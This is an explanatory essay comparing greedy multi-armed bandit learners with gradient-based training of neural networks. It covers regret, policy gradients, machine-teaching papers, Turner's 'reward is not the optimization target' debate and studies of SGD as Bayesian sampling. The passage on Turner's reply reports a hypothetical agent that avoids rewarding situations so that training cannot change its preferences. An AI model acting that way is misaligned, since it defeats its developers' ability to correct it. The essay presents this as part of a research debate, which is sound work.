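# Greedy-learner theories and gradient-based training: which assumptions hold

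## What a greedy learner is and what gradient-based training does

A greedy learner always takes the option it currently estimates to be best and never tries another just to gain information. Much of the mathematics of trial-and-error learning starts from the greedy learner, either as a baseline to beat or as a model of how people and simple programs behave. So does some work on teaching, in which a more knowledgeable agent steers what the learner learns. Neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, learn differently. Engineers adjust a network's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds to an input) in many small steps, each in the direction that most quickly improves some measure of performance.

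Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, often reason about gradient-based training as though the network were a greedy learner. If the comparison holds, theorems about greedy learners also apply to neural networks. A network might then settle early on mediocre behaviour and stay there, or a teacher who knows the learning rule might predict and steer it. If the comparison fails, those theorems may still be true, but they would not apply to neural networks. Judging the comparison requires careful definitions, because "greedy" has several meanings in this literature and forms of gradient-based training differ in who supplies the data.

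### Bandits, regret and the greedy rule

The usual setting for the theory is the multi-armed bandit. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the name to a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay differently. In each round, the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. It does not know the distributions and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. A news site choosing a headline for each visitor faces this problem, as does a doctor choosing among treatments for a series of patients.

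Because only the chosen arm produces evidence, every choice does two jobs. It earns a reward now, and it determines what the learner will know later. Exploitation means choosing what looks best on present information; exploration means trying an arm in order to find out about it. The standard measure of how well a learner handles the conflict is regret, the total reward it loses by not having played the best arm from the start:

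regret after T rounds = T × (average reward of the best arm) − (sum of the average rewards of the arms actually played)

A learner that spends 100 rounds on an arm worth 0.5 on average, when another is worth 0.7, has a regret of 20. Theorists care mostly about how regret grows. If it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the learner has learned in the long run. If it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the learner keeps losing reward at a constant rate, which the literature usually calls failure.

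The greedy rule is the simplest strategy anyone would think of. Keep the average reward of each arm so far and play the arm with the highest average. The bookkeeping is tiny, since after the n-th reward from an arm

new average = old average + (reward − old average) / n

and the learner therefore needs only two numbers per arm, an average and a count.

Suppose there are two arms. The better one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the worse one with probability 0.5; otherwise the reward is 0. The learner tries each arm once and then follows the greedy rule. The first two tries have four possible outcomes.

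| First reward, better arm | First reward, worse arm | Probability | What follows under the greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | It plays the better arm for good |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | A tie, which later rewards settle |
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | A tie, until one arm pays 1 and keeps the lead for good |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | It plays the worse arm for good |

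The last row shows the classic failure. The better arm now has an average of 0 and the worse arm an average of 1, so the learner plays the worse arm. That arm's average will drift down towards its true value of 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because it already includes one success. The better arm's average stays at 0 because it can change only when the learner plays that arm, and the learner always plays the arm with the higher average. After one unlucky draw, the learner therefore keeps playing the worse arm and loses 0.2 per round on average, or about 200 over 1,000 rounds. More experience does not help because it all comes from the worse arm.

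The chance of getting stuck on the worse arm is at least 0.15. If the learner breaks ties by a coin toss, the worse arm is the first to succeed in 5 out of 12 of the cases where both arms began with 0, which adds roughly 0.06. A run of bad luck after both arms succeed at first can also leave the learner stuck on the worse arm.

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, use a similar pair of arms, one that always pays 1/2 and one that pays 1 with probability 3/4, and find that the greedy learner gets stuck on the worse arm with probability 1/4. They attribute this to partial feedback, meaning that the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. If each round revealed what every arm would have paid, the greedy rule would work well, because the learner would keep updating its averages for the arms it neglected. Picking whatever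 best fits the data has good guarantees in ordinary statistical learning, where the dataset is given in advance, but it fails once the learner's own choices determine the data.

Bandit algorithms fix the fault by exploring on purpose. The simplest fix, ε-greedy, plays a random arm in a small fraction of rounds. The more refined upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each arm's average, which is large when the arm has had few tries, so that it returns to neglected arms. Foster and Rakhlin show that, for a given number of arms and up to logarithmic factors, the regret of ε-greedy grows no faster than T to the power 2/3, and that of UCB no faster than the square root of T. The square-root rate is about the best any algorithm can guarantee.

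Greedy learners occur in practice. Shoppers who read reviews and buy what looks best collectively act as one. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) point out that exploration burdens the present user for the benefit of later ones, and that a shopping platform cannot force its customers to try unfamiliar products. They also prove a general theorem on when greedy learners fail, which covers problems where the reward of one arm carries information about others.

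### Gradient steps, with and without right answers

Supervised learning is training from examples that come with the right answer. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from that answer. For a language model predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.10, the loss is 2.30; if it was 0.12, the loss is 2.12. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient step moves all the parameters the other way:

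new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

Engineers usually set the step size, also called the learning rate, to a small value so that no single batch of examples changes the model much.

Reinforcement learning supplies no right answers, only rewards for what the learner did. Here the model acts as a policy, a probability distribution over actions, and the objective is the policy's expected reward. In the bandit setting the policy can keep a score for each arm and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function:

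probability of arm a = exp(score of a) / (sum of exp(score) over all arms)

Equal scores give equal probabilities, and raising one arm's score by 1 multiplies its odds against any other arm by about 2.7. Every arm with a finite score has a probability above zero.

The learner cannot compute the gradient of expected reward directly, because it does not know the average rewards. It estimates the gradient from the actions it samples, and this is what "policy gradient" means. *Small steps no more* (2025), a theoretical study of the method in its barest form, gives the update in full. The policy draws an arm a and receives a reward R. The score of a then changes by

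step size × (1 − probability of a) × R

and the score of each other arm b changes by

− step size × (probability of b) × R

To see what this does on average, take one arm a and consider every draw that could occur. With a probability equal to its own share, a itself comes up, and its score moves by the first expression. Otherwise some other arm comes up and a's score falls by the second. Weighting each case by its probability and collecting terms gives

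expected change in the score of a = step size × (probability of a) × (average reward of a − average reward of the policy)

The bracketed term sets the direction of the change, so an arm gains if its reward is above the policy's current average and loses if it is below. The probability in front scales the speed of the change, because the learner gets evidence about an arm only when it draws that arm.

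A policy that chooses each of the two arms from before with probability 0.5 earns 0.6 on average. In expectation, the better arm's score then rises by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 times the step size, and the worse arm's score falls by the same amount. If the policy instead starts with a probability of 0.01 for the better arm, it earns 0.502 on average, and that arm's score rises by an expected 0.01 × 0.198, or about 0.002 times the step size. The expected update still favors the better arm, but it is about 25 times smaller.

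An unlucky start ruins the greedy learner, but its effect on this policy depends on the step size. Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 0.5 for each arm, draws the better arm and gets a reward of 0, then draws the worse arm and gets 1. The first reward changes nothing, because every term in the update contains R. The second moves the two scores apart by exactly one step size. With a step size of 0.1, the better arm still has a probability of about 0.475, and the policy will soon draw it again. With a step size of 10, the same two draws leave the better arm with a probability of about 0.00005, so for practical purposes the policy is close to being as stuck as the greedy learner.

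The learner usually subtracts a baseline from the reward before making the step. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh use the running average of past rewards as the baseline. A reward of 0 then falls below the baseline and lowers the score of the arm that produced it. A baseline that does not depend on the arm drawn makes individual steps less noisy without affecting the expected change.

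A language model fits the same scheme. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) maps the terms as follows: the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each possible response can therefore be treated as an arm. The large complication is that a language model doesn't store a separate score for each response. The probabilities of all responses depend on the same parameters, so a step that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others, including responses the model has never produced. The formula for the expected change is therefore exact for a table of independent scores, but in a network it describes only one of the influences on a response's probability.

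### Who supplies the data

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they use gradient steps to train the model to predict each next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The text exists before training begins, and the model's predictions don't affect which text comes next. Each example also contains the right answer, so pretraining is supervised learning in Foster and Rakhlin's sense.

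Reinforcement learning starts from the pretrained network, called the base model. The model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and samples one or more responses from its current distribution. These are scored by a program that checks the final answer, a set of software tests, a person, or a second model trained to imitate people's preferences. A policy gradient step makes the higher-scoring responses more likely, and the updated model produces the next batch. The model therefore learns from responses it generated itself, though developers still choose the prompts and the scoring method.

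According to *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026), standard practice is to discard these samples after the round of updates that uses them, so only the network's parameters remain at the end. There is no stored list of arms and their average rewards.

Zhao and colleagues classify post-training methods mainly by where the data comes from. On-policy learning uses responses that the current model has just generated. Off-policy learning uses other data, such as expert demonstrations, a stronger model's outputs, or responses from an earlier version of the same model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, is off-policy, and many training pipelines mix the two kinds of learning. Zhao and colleagues note that only off-policy data can show a model behaviour it would not reliably produce by itself, while only on-policy data can expose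 the mistakes it actually makes.

Suppose a model uses a softmax over next tokens, again with an independent score for each, and gives one token a probability of 0.01. If that token appears next in the pretraining text, the gradient step raises its score by 0.99 times the step size, which is close to the largest increase possible. How often the token appears depends on the text, not on the model. Under reinforcement learning, the model has to produce an equally improbable response before that response can receive any reward, so the expected update includes a factor of 0.01. The bandit problem of the neglected arm therefore arises in reinforcement learning but has no close counterpart in pretraining, where the text supplies evidence about options the model had nearly ruled out.

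### Three things people call greedy

In bandit theory the word describes a choice of action. The learner compares its estimates of the arms and plays the highest.

Gradient descent is greedy in another sense. Each step changes the parameters in the direction of fastest immediate improvement, regardless of where later steps will lead. Behaviour can still vary widely under this kind of greed. For example, a policy that gives two arms equal probability can take the steepest available step and still play the worse arm half the time. It therefore doesn't follow from "gradient descent is greedy" that the model never tries options that look inferior, because that conclusion depends on a different meaning of "greedy".

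A teacher can also be greedy, always picking the example that improves the learner most right now without planning for later lessons. Its learner may follow any rule. By contrast, the teaching game in *Ad Hoc Teamwork Modeled with Multi-armed Bandits* (Barrett and Stone, 2011) has a greedy learner and a teacher that is not greedy, since the teacher may give up some of its own reward now to improve what the learner picks later.

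### The assumptions to be tested

Barrett and Stone's learner has nearly all the features that greedy-learner theories rely on. It keeps the average of the rewards it has observed from each arm, plays the arm with the highest average, and tries an arm for information only if it has never seen that arm before. They describe its behaviour as "fixed and known", and count this among the limitations of their model. Their description of the learner contains five assumptions.

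1. The update picks the best-looking option. New evidence can move the learner all at once from one arm to another, and whatever has the highest estimate gets every subsequent choice. A policy gradient step moves probability by degrees, so the issue is whether many such steps add up to the same thing.

2. Memory is a simple record of the past. An average and a count for each arm contain everything the learner will ever use, and the order in which the rewards arrived makes no difference. A network's past survives only in its parameters, where each step has acted on the result of the steps before it.

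3. There is no exploration. Once past its first tries, the learner never plays an arm that looks worse than another.

4. Only the immediate payoff counts. The learner is myopic: in choosing, it gives no weight to how the choice will affect its later data or its later learning.

5. The rule is fixed. The learner responds to evidence in one known way, which does not change while it learns. A teacher needs this in order to calculate what an example will do. For a neural network the assumption is ambiguous, since it could refer to the procedure that engineers apply to the parameters or to the way the resulting network responds to new information in its input.

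The assumptions about exploration and immediate payoff are separate, though they are easy to confuse because the greedy bandit learner satisfies both. A softmax policy chooses at random, so it regularly draws arms that look inferior, without calculating that the information will be useful later. *Small steps no more* stresses that the gradient bandit algorithm computes no exploration bonus of the kind UCB uses. Such a learner explores but is still myopic, so evidence that a trained model tries many things is not evidence that its training assigns any value to the information it might gain.

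## The case that gradient training can be treated as a greedy, fixed learner

Engineers who train a neural network choose its update rule and step size, and they can read every parameter between steps. A network in training therefore resembles the learner in a bandit teaching game, in that a teacher can work out in advance how it will respond to any demonstration. On this view, a theory of teaching requires only that the learner respond to evidence by a known, fixed rule and not plan ahead, and gradient descent meets both conditions. Some writing on alignment adds that gradient training strengthens only what a model already does, much as a greedy learner gathers evidence only about the arm it already favours.

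The pieces of this case come from separate literatures on robot teamwork, machine teaching and AI alignment, and they are not equally strong.

### Teaching a learner that follows its averages

*To Teach or not to Teach?* (Stone and Kraus, 2010) begins with a robot built to collect aluminium cans from one of two beaches each day. At the start of each month it tries each beach once, then for the rest of the month it goes to whichever has yielded more cans per trip. Years later, when nobody can reprogram it, a newer robot arrives. The newer robot can also reach a third, better beach, and it has information from a website about how many cans to expect at each. The two robots cannot communicate directly, but each can observe where the other went and what it brought back.

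In bandit terms, there are three arms, named best, middle and worst by their true averages. The newer robot is the teacher and can pull any arm. The old robot is the learner and can pull only the middle and worst arms. They take turns, teacher first, for a number of rounds that the teacher knows. The teacher wants the largest combined total.

Pulling the best arm earns the most on that turn but gives the learner no information it can use. Pulling the middle arm earns less, but it may raise that arm's observed average enough for the learner to switch to it. Stone and Kraus call this teaching, and it sacrifices the difference between the best and middle arms' average rewards. Suppose the arms average 10, 9 and 5, and the learner has seen one reward from each of its own arms, 6 from the middle and 7 from the worst. It will pull the worst arm next. If the teacher pulls the best arm, the expected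 total for the round is 10 + 5 = 15. If the teacher pulls the middle arm and gets more than 8, that arm's observed average passes 7 and the learner switches. When the chance of such a reward is above one half, the expected total is more than 9 + (9 + 5)/2 = 16, so the teacher should pull the middle arm.

If every reward is 0 or 1 and one round remains, teaching pays under two conditions. One more success must be enough to lift the middle arm's average above the worst arm's, and

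best − middle < middle × (middle − worst)

where each name stands for that arm's probability of paying 1. The left side is the cost of the lesson. The right side is the chance that the demonstration succeeds, multiplied by what the learner then gains by switching.

*Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of this work, gives a case where teaching is slightly worse than not teaching in the last round. The arms succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.16, and the learner has seen one success in three pulls of the middle arm and two in five of the worst. Teaching reduces the teacher's expected reward by 0.1 and raises the learner's by 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096, so the teacher should take the best arm. With two rounds left, the learner can use the lesson twice, and teaching gives a higher expected total, 1.354 against 1.320.

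Having more rounds left can also make teaching less worthwhile. Stone and Kraus construct an example in which the worst arm's average is ahead by so little that a single failure would put it behind. With one round left, the teacher should risk a lesson that sacrifices little expected reward, but with two left it does better not to teach, because the learner will almost certainly pull the worst arm, see it fail and correct itself.

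Stone and Kraus also prove that it is never optimal for the teacher to pull the worst arm, even to show the learner how poor it is. The proof works by induction on the number of rounds left. With one round left, pulling the worst arm gives an expected total of at most worst + middle, which is less than the best + worst that pulling the best arm guarantees in expectation. With more rounds left, any plan that opens with the worst arm can be compared with a rival plan in which the teacher keeps pulling the best arm while watching the rewards that the learner draws. If those rewards eventually reveal where the original plan would have led, the teacher follows that plan from there on, having already made several extra pulls of the best arm. If they never do, the teacher ends with more pulls of the best arm and fewer of the worst. The rival plan has the higher expected total in both cases.

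By similar arguments, the teacher should not teach when the learner is about to choose the middle arm or has not yet tried one of its arms, because the learner's own next pull makes the lesson unnecessary.

To find the best plan over many rounds, the teacher uses a dynamic program, which solves the shortest version of the problem first and builds longer ones from the stored answers. Five numbers describe any situation, namely the pulls and successes of each of the learner's two arms and the number of rounds left. The pulls and successes determine the learner's next move, so the teacher never has to guess it. With no rounds left, every situation is worth zero. For one round left, the teacher computes the expected total from pulling the best arm and from pulling the middle arm, then stores the better choice and its value. For two rounds left, it repeats the calculation, adding the stored value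 of the situation each outcome leads to, and it continues this way back to the present.

Computing time and memory grow at most as the fifth power of the number of rounds. In one example with 15 rounds, the program evaluated 81,600 situations and recommended teaching in 1,300 of them. A teacher that knew only the averages could not plan correctly. With four rounds left and the same probabilities as before, the teacher should not teach a learner that has seen one success in three pulls of the middle arm, but should teach one that has seen two in six, even though the averages are identical.

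The results extend to more than three arms, where the teacher should still never pull the worst one. Stone and Kraus can find the exact answer efficiently only in the last round when rewards follow a bell curve. They also relax the assumption that the learner never explores. If it picks an arm at random 1% of the time, the totals in the first example stay close to 16 and 15, so teaching is still worthwhile.

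### A teammate that reacts to recent actions

Stone and colleagues study another learner, which acts at the same time as the teacher. A table gives the payoff for each pair of actions. The learner assumes that the teacher will keep choosing actions in the same proportions as in its last few actions, and plays the best reply, except that with a fixed probability it acts at random. It keeps no averages of rewards.

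| | Learner plays 0 | Learner plays 1 | Learner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher plays 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher plays 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Teacher plays 2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

Suppose the teacher and the learner have both been playing action 0 for a payoff of 25. The learner remembers one action and never acts at random. The teacher wants to reach the payoff of 40. If it jumps straight to action 2, the learner is still replying to action 0, so the payoff drops to 0 before the learner catches up. Measured against a constant payoff of 40, the total loss is 15 + 40 = 55. If the teacher instead goes through action 1, the payoffs are 25, 10, 33 and then 40, and the total loss is 15 + 30 + 7 = 52, even though this route takes one turn longer.

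A longer memory can change which route is better. If the learner remembers three actions, the teacher must repeat an action before the learner moves, and on the table's payoffs the direct jump loses 95 while the gradual route loses 96. (The paper prints 106 for the gradual route, apparently because it enters the first loss as 25 instead of 15.) A longer memory also makes planning much harder. With a one-action memory, the time to find the best plan grows as the cube of the number of actions. With longer memories the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. In under 30 seconds on a laptop, the program could handle 60 actions per player with a memory of one, but only four with a memory of five.

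Random action by the learner causes less trouble. The teacher replaces each payoff in the table with its expected value and plans as before, though the best destination for the learner can change if it acts at random often enough. In one example, the best destination stays the same when the learner acts at random 30% of the time but changes at 40%.

Teaching theory therefore does not need two of the assumptions listed earlier. This learner keeps no reward averages and may explore, but the teacher can still plan because it knows the learner's rule, including how often the learner acts at random. A gradient learner's rule seems to be known at least as well as an old robot's.

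### Teaching a learner that takes gradient steps

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, make the transfer explicit. Their student is a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an input by a parameter and adds up the results. In each round, the teacher picks one example and the student takes one gradient step on it. The goal is to bring the student's parameters to a target in as few rounds as possible. The best-informed teacher, which they call omniscient, has access to the target and to the student's current parameters, loss function and step size.

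Write w for the current parameters, w* for the target, g for the gradient of the loss on the chosen example and η for the step size. The step takes the student to w − ηg. Subtracting the target and squaring the length of what remains gives the new squared distance:

‖w − ηg − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w − w*, g⟩

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The first term on the right is the current distance, which the teacher's choice cannot affect. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example. It is large when the student's answer is far off, and it always adds to the distance. They call the inner product the example's usefulness, since it measures how well the step lines up with the direction the student needs to move. The teacher picks the example that minimises η² × difficulty −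 2η × usefulness. Because difficulty is multiplied by the square of the step size, it matters more relative to usefulness when steps are large.

An example with one parameter shows the tradeoff. The student predicts wx from input x and starts at w = 0. The target is w = 1, so the correct label is x. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient at the start is (0 − x) × x = −x², and a step of size 0.5 moves w to 0.5x².

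| Input | η² × difficulty | 2η × usefulness | New parameter | New squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.414 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The input 1.414 brings the student to the target in one step. The input 2 is twice as useful, but its difficulty increases by more than that, which cancels the whole gain. The student ends up as far past the target as it was short of it before the step.

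Now suppose that the true step size is 1 but the teacher still believes it is 0.5. The same input of 1.414 takes the parameter to 2. If the teacher observes this but keeps its mistaken step size, it will choose 1.414 again, and the parameter will alternate between 0 and 2 forever. Overestimating the step size does less harm. If the true step size is 0.25, the same input halves the remaining distance every time. The teacher could also learn from its error, since a move of 2 where it predicted 1 implies a step size twice the one it assumed. It can make that correction only because it knows the form of the rule and is missing only the step size.

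The teacher in this method looks only one step ahead. Liu and colleagues point out that n candidate examples and T steps give n to the power T possible lesson sequences, far too many to search. They prove that if the teacher can construct any example up to a given size, looking one step ahead is still enough for each lesson to reduce the distance to the target by at least a fixed fraction, for squared loss and several other common losses. The number of lessons then grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. If every lesson halves the distance, ten lessons reduce it about a thousandfold. They also show that the omniscient teacher is never slower than one that picks at random, for squared loss and examples of bounded size.

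The experiments mostly use a harder setting, in which the teacher must choose examples from a fixed pool. On artificial data, three kinds of linear model converged much faster with a teacher than with randomly drawn examples. They also converged faster than students trained on the omniscient teacher's examples without its ordering, so the gain came partly from the order. On handwritten digits, the teacher tended to start with easy examples and gradually move to hard ones.

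Liu and colleagues also taught only the final layer of a neural network that classifies small photographs, and again saw faster convergence. This is their closest experiment to modern practice, but a final layer that receives fixed features from the layers below is still a linear model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works when a step also changes the features. The omniscient teacher also took its target parameters from a network that ordinary training had already produced. Someone compressing a large model into a smaller one has such a target, and so may an attacker trying to push a recommendation system towards a chosen state; Liu and colleagues give both as applications. A developer training a model to do something new usually knows the update rule completely but has no target parameters.

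### When the teacher knows less

Most teachers outside a laboratory cannot read the student's parameters, so the 2017 paper offers two alternatives to the omniscient teacher, which can. The surrogate teacher has access only to the student's outputs. It estimates an example's usefulness as the student's loss on it minus the target model's loss. When the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, this estimate never exceeds the true usefulness. The imitation teacher trains a copy of the student on the student's answers and chooses examples as if it were teaching the copy. On the artificial data, the surrogate teacher did poorly with one of the three linear models when teacher and student represented the examples differently, while the imitation teacher sped up learning for all three. On the digits, the imitation teacher did nearly as well as the omniscient one.

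In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2018) study a teacher that cannot see the student's parameters and describes each example by different features from those the student uses. The teacher learns about the student by setting exams. If the student answers with a numerical score and the teacher uses d features, d suitably varied questions let the teacher solve for the student's parameters, expressed in its own features. When the two sets of features differ only by a rotation or reflection, one exam at the start is enough, because the teacher can then calculate every later update. Otherwise, it has to examine the student in each round. If the student returns only a yes-or-no label, the teacher can estimate the parameters only approximately, and it must know their overall size. Liu and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the examining teacher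 still brings the student to the target faster than random examples would.

The teacher does not know the "black box" student's parameters or features, but it does know the loss function and the optimisation algorithm. For simplicity, the 2018 paper also assumes that the teacher knows the step size, though it notes that this assumption could be dropped. A teacher can therefore make up for much of what it doesn't know about a linear student by querying it, provided that it knows what kind of rule the student follows. Even a teacher that knows the rule perfectly cannot rely on these recoveries and guarantees for large networks, which lack the linearity and convex loss that the results require.

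### The argument that gradient descent is greedy and local

Alignment writers make a related argument about training in which nobody chooses lessons to steer the parameters towards a known target. Each gradient step is greedy, because it takes the steepest improvement available now, and local, because it changes the parameters only slightly. The strongest version of the argument is that gradient training can reinforce what a model already does but cannot lead it to a way of thinking it has never used.

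The usual point of reference is alignment researcher Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), on whether a system trained by reinforcement learning will come to seek reward for its own sake. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He argues that training does not produce such systems by default, because "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". By this he means that reward changes how the agent decides, without necessarily becoming the agent's goal.

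One of Turner's examples is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. When the reward arrives, the network is processing trash and bins, so the update strengthens habits that involve them. The AI has never chosen anything for the sake of the button, so training has never strengthened such a choice. When the AI later works out what the button does, its habits give it no reason to press the button. Turner adds that learning most easily extends existing habits. For example, someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can readily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

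The button is like an arm that the learner has never pulled. If the theorems that guarantee convergence to the policy with the most reward applied, the learner would eventually try the button, but Turner denies that they apply. He argues that an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself, so real agents will not explore that thoroughly.

The words "greedy and local" come from a critic in the comments under the essay, not from the essay's author. The critic offered them as a guess at the reasoning and then questioned it. The critic agreed that gradient descent does not find optimal policies, but saw no reason for it to fail in this way. The critic argued that where the reward and the task differ, a policy that maximizes expected reward will tend to score higher than one that does the task, and a higher score is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to favour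 it. Reward signals are imperfect, so they differ from the task in ordinary training, without any special exploration. The critic also asked how GPT-3 had come to work with the meanings of words. If training could only extend what a model was already doing, GPT-3 should have stayed with statistical associations between words.

In his reply, Turner defended a weaker claim than the bold form. He accepted that training creates abilities out of random initial parameters, and held only that each refinement is small and depends on the parameters already in place. He noted that GPT-3 learned from text that supplied the desired output at every step, which reinforcement learning does not provide. He said his claim was mostly about exploration and about agents that influence their own training. For example, an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for raspberries might now face a maze containing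 a blueberry worth 100. If the agent never enters the maze, no update can draw it towards blueberries, and an agent that understood its own training might stay out to keep its current tastes. Another commenter found this odd, since an agent that could foresee the update would also foresee the reward and go and get it.

The part of the argument that survives this exchange is a claim about data. A learner that rarely tries an option gets little data about it, which is the familiar "neglected arm" problem. How much this affects language models depends on how widely they sample, and has to be determined by experiment.

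A later correction to the essay further weakens the bold form. The essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that led up to it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as "not true in general" and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The two descriptions differ because a gradient step can reinforce an action by strengthening a computation that played no part in choosing it. If a network scores an action as a × (signal A) + b × (signal B), with both signals equal to 1, a equal to 1 and b equal to 0, then signal A alone produces the score. But the score's gradient with respect to each weight equals the signal that the weight multiplies, so a step that reinforces the action raises a and b by the same amount, and signal B then influences the action too.

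In 2023 Turner also added a note limiting the argument to policy gradient methods that learn without a model of their environment. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

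Language models raise a difficulty that the essay leaves open, since Turner writes that he had not analysed how pretraining changes the computations from which reinforcement learning starts. A base model has trained on text full of rewards, examinations and people trying to please a judge, so it can represent the idea of seeking reward before it receives any. Turner has since accepted this point and dropped his argument that such thoughts would come too late to be reinforced. Even if training could only amplify what a model already does, a base model can already imitate someone who works for the reward.

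## Two cases against: a different kind of learner, or two learners at once

The comparison between gradient training and a greedy learner is based on the individual step, which is small, known in advance and aimed at immediate improvement. Critics reject the comparison on two grounds. Some argue that the steps matter little, because almost any procedure that fits the training data would produce much the same behaviour. Others accept the description of the steps but deny that we can infer anything from it about the resulting network.

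### How often training finds each function

A large network has more parameters than training examples, so a vast number of parameter settings fit the examples perfectly but disagree about new inputs. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates each gradient step from a small batch of examples. Yet it usually ends at a setting that generalises, meaning it does well on new inputs. If the path of the gradient steps explains this, then the greediness of the steps is central to what a network learns. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, argue that the network's architecture is the main explanation and the path is a secondary influence.

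Their standard of comparison is a procedure with no path at all. Draw all of a network's parameters at random, throw the network away if it gets any training example wrong, and note which function the survivors compute. By Bayes' rule, a function f that fits the training set S turns up among the survivors with probability

P(f given S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the chance that a random network computes f, and P(S) is the chance that a random network fits the training set. Suppose that one random network in a million computes f, one in a billion computes g, and both functions fit the data. The survivors then compute f a thousand times as often as g. Mingard and colleagues claim that SGD, run many times from different starting points, also ends at f far more often than at g, and in roughly the same proportion.

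To test this, they trained a network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, labelled odd or even, and stopped after the first pass through the data in which it made no errors. They then recorded its answers on 100 other images and counted each pattern of 100 answers as one function. There are about 10³⁰ possible patterns. They repeated the training up to a million times, with new random starting parameters each time. They couldn't run the random procedure directly, because almost no random network labels 10,000 images correctly, so they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process instead. This is a mathematical approximation that becomes exact as the network's layers grow infinitely wide.

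The two samples shared 913 patterns, which made up 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under Bayesian sampling. A few dozen patterns accounted for 90% of the probability in each, and a pattern's frequencies in the two samples usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Average error on the 100 images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with other architectures, with clothing images and film reviews, and with several variants of SGD.

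The agreement is a little less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates for individual images gave a good estimate of how often a whole pattern occurred. Much of the match therefore arises because both methods misclassify the same few images most often, and at similar rates.

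Researchers have offered two explanations for why a sequence of greedy steps would imitate random sampling. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that SGD would sample from the Bayesian distribution if the noise in its gradients stayed constant and had the same strength in every direction. Real gradient noise doesn't meet these conditions, so Mingard and colleagues prefer a rougher argument about volume. The regions of parameter space that compute different functions differ in size by many orders of magnitude. If a function's region is enormous, SGD will probably reach it from an enormous number of starting points, whatever the details of the steps.

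That argument implies that the match should weaken when the regions differ less in size, as they do when some labels are wrong. When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the path mattered a great deal. The patterns found by both methods still held 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the probability under gradient training, and the gradient-trained networks had an error rate of 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Bayesian method.

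The method cannot be scaled up far. Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs needed, so a million runs would become a trillion.

### Finding networks without gradients

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, ran the random procedure, which they call "guess and check". They drew every parameter uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept only networks that classified all the training images correctly. The network had more than 10,000 parameters, so it could fit the training images perfectly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. But the networks found by guessing reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that parameter settings that generalise well occupy more of parameter space than settings that do not, a claim known as the volume hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose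 (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, note that this hypothesis leads to similar predictions to the Bayesian-sampling claim, since engineers usually draw a network's starting parameters from a uniform or Gaussian distribution.

Guessing works only on tiny problems. Chiang and colleagues used two classes of image and between 2 and 32 training examples. A guesser with an even chance on each label fits 16 examples once in about 65,000 tries and 32 examples once in about 4 billion. For somewhat larger training sets, they switched to other searches that use no gradients, such as trying random changes near the best network so far. The networks they found also generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. But a search that builds on its best result so far is itself greedy, so its success shows that gradients are unnecessary, but greedy search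 may still be needed.

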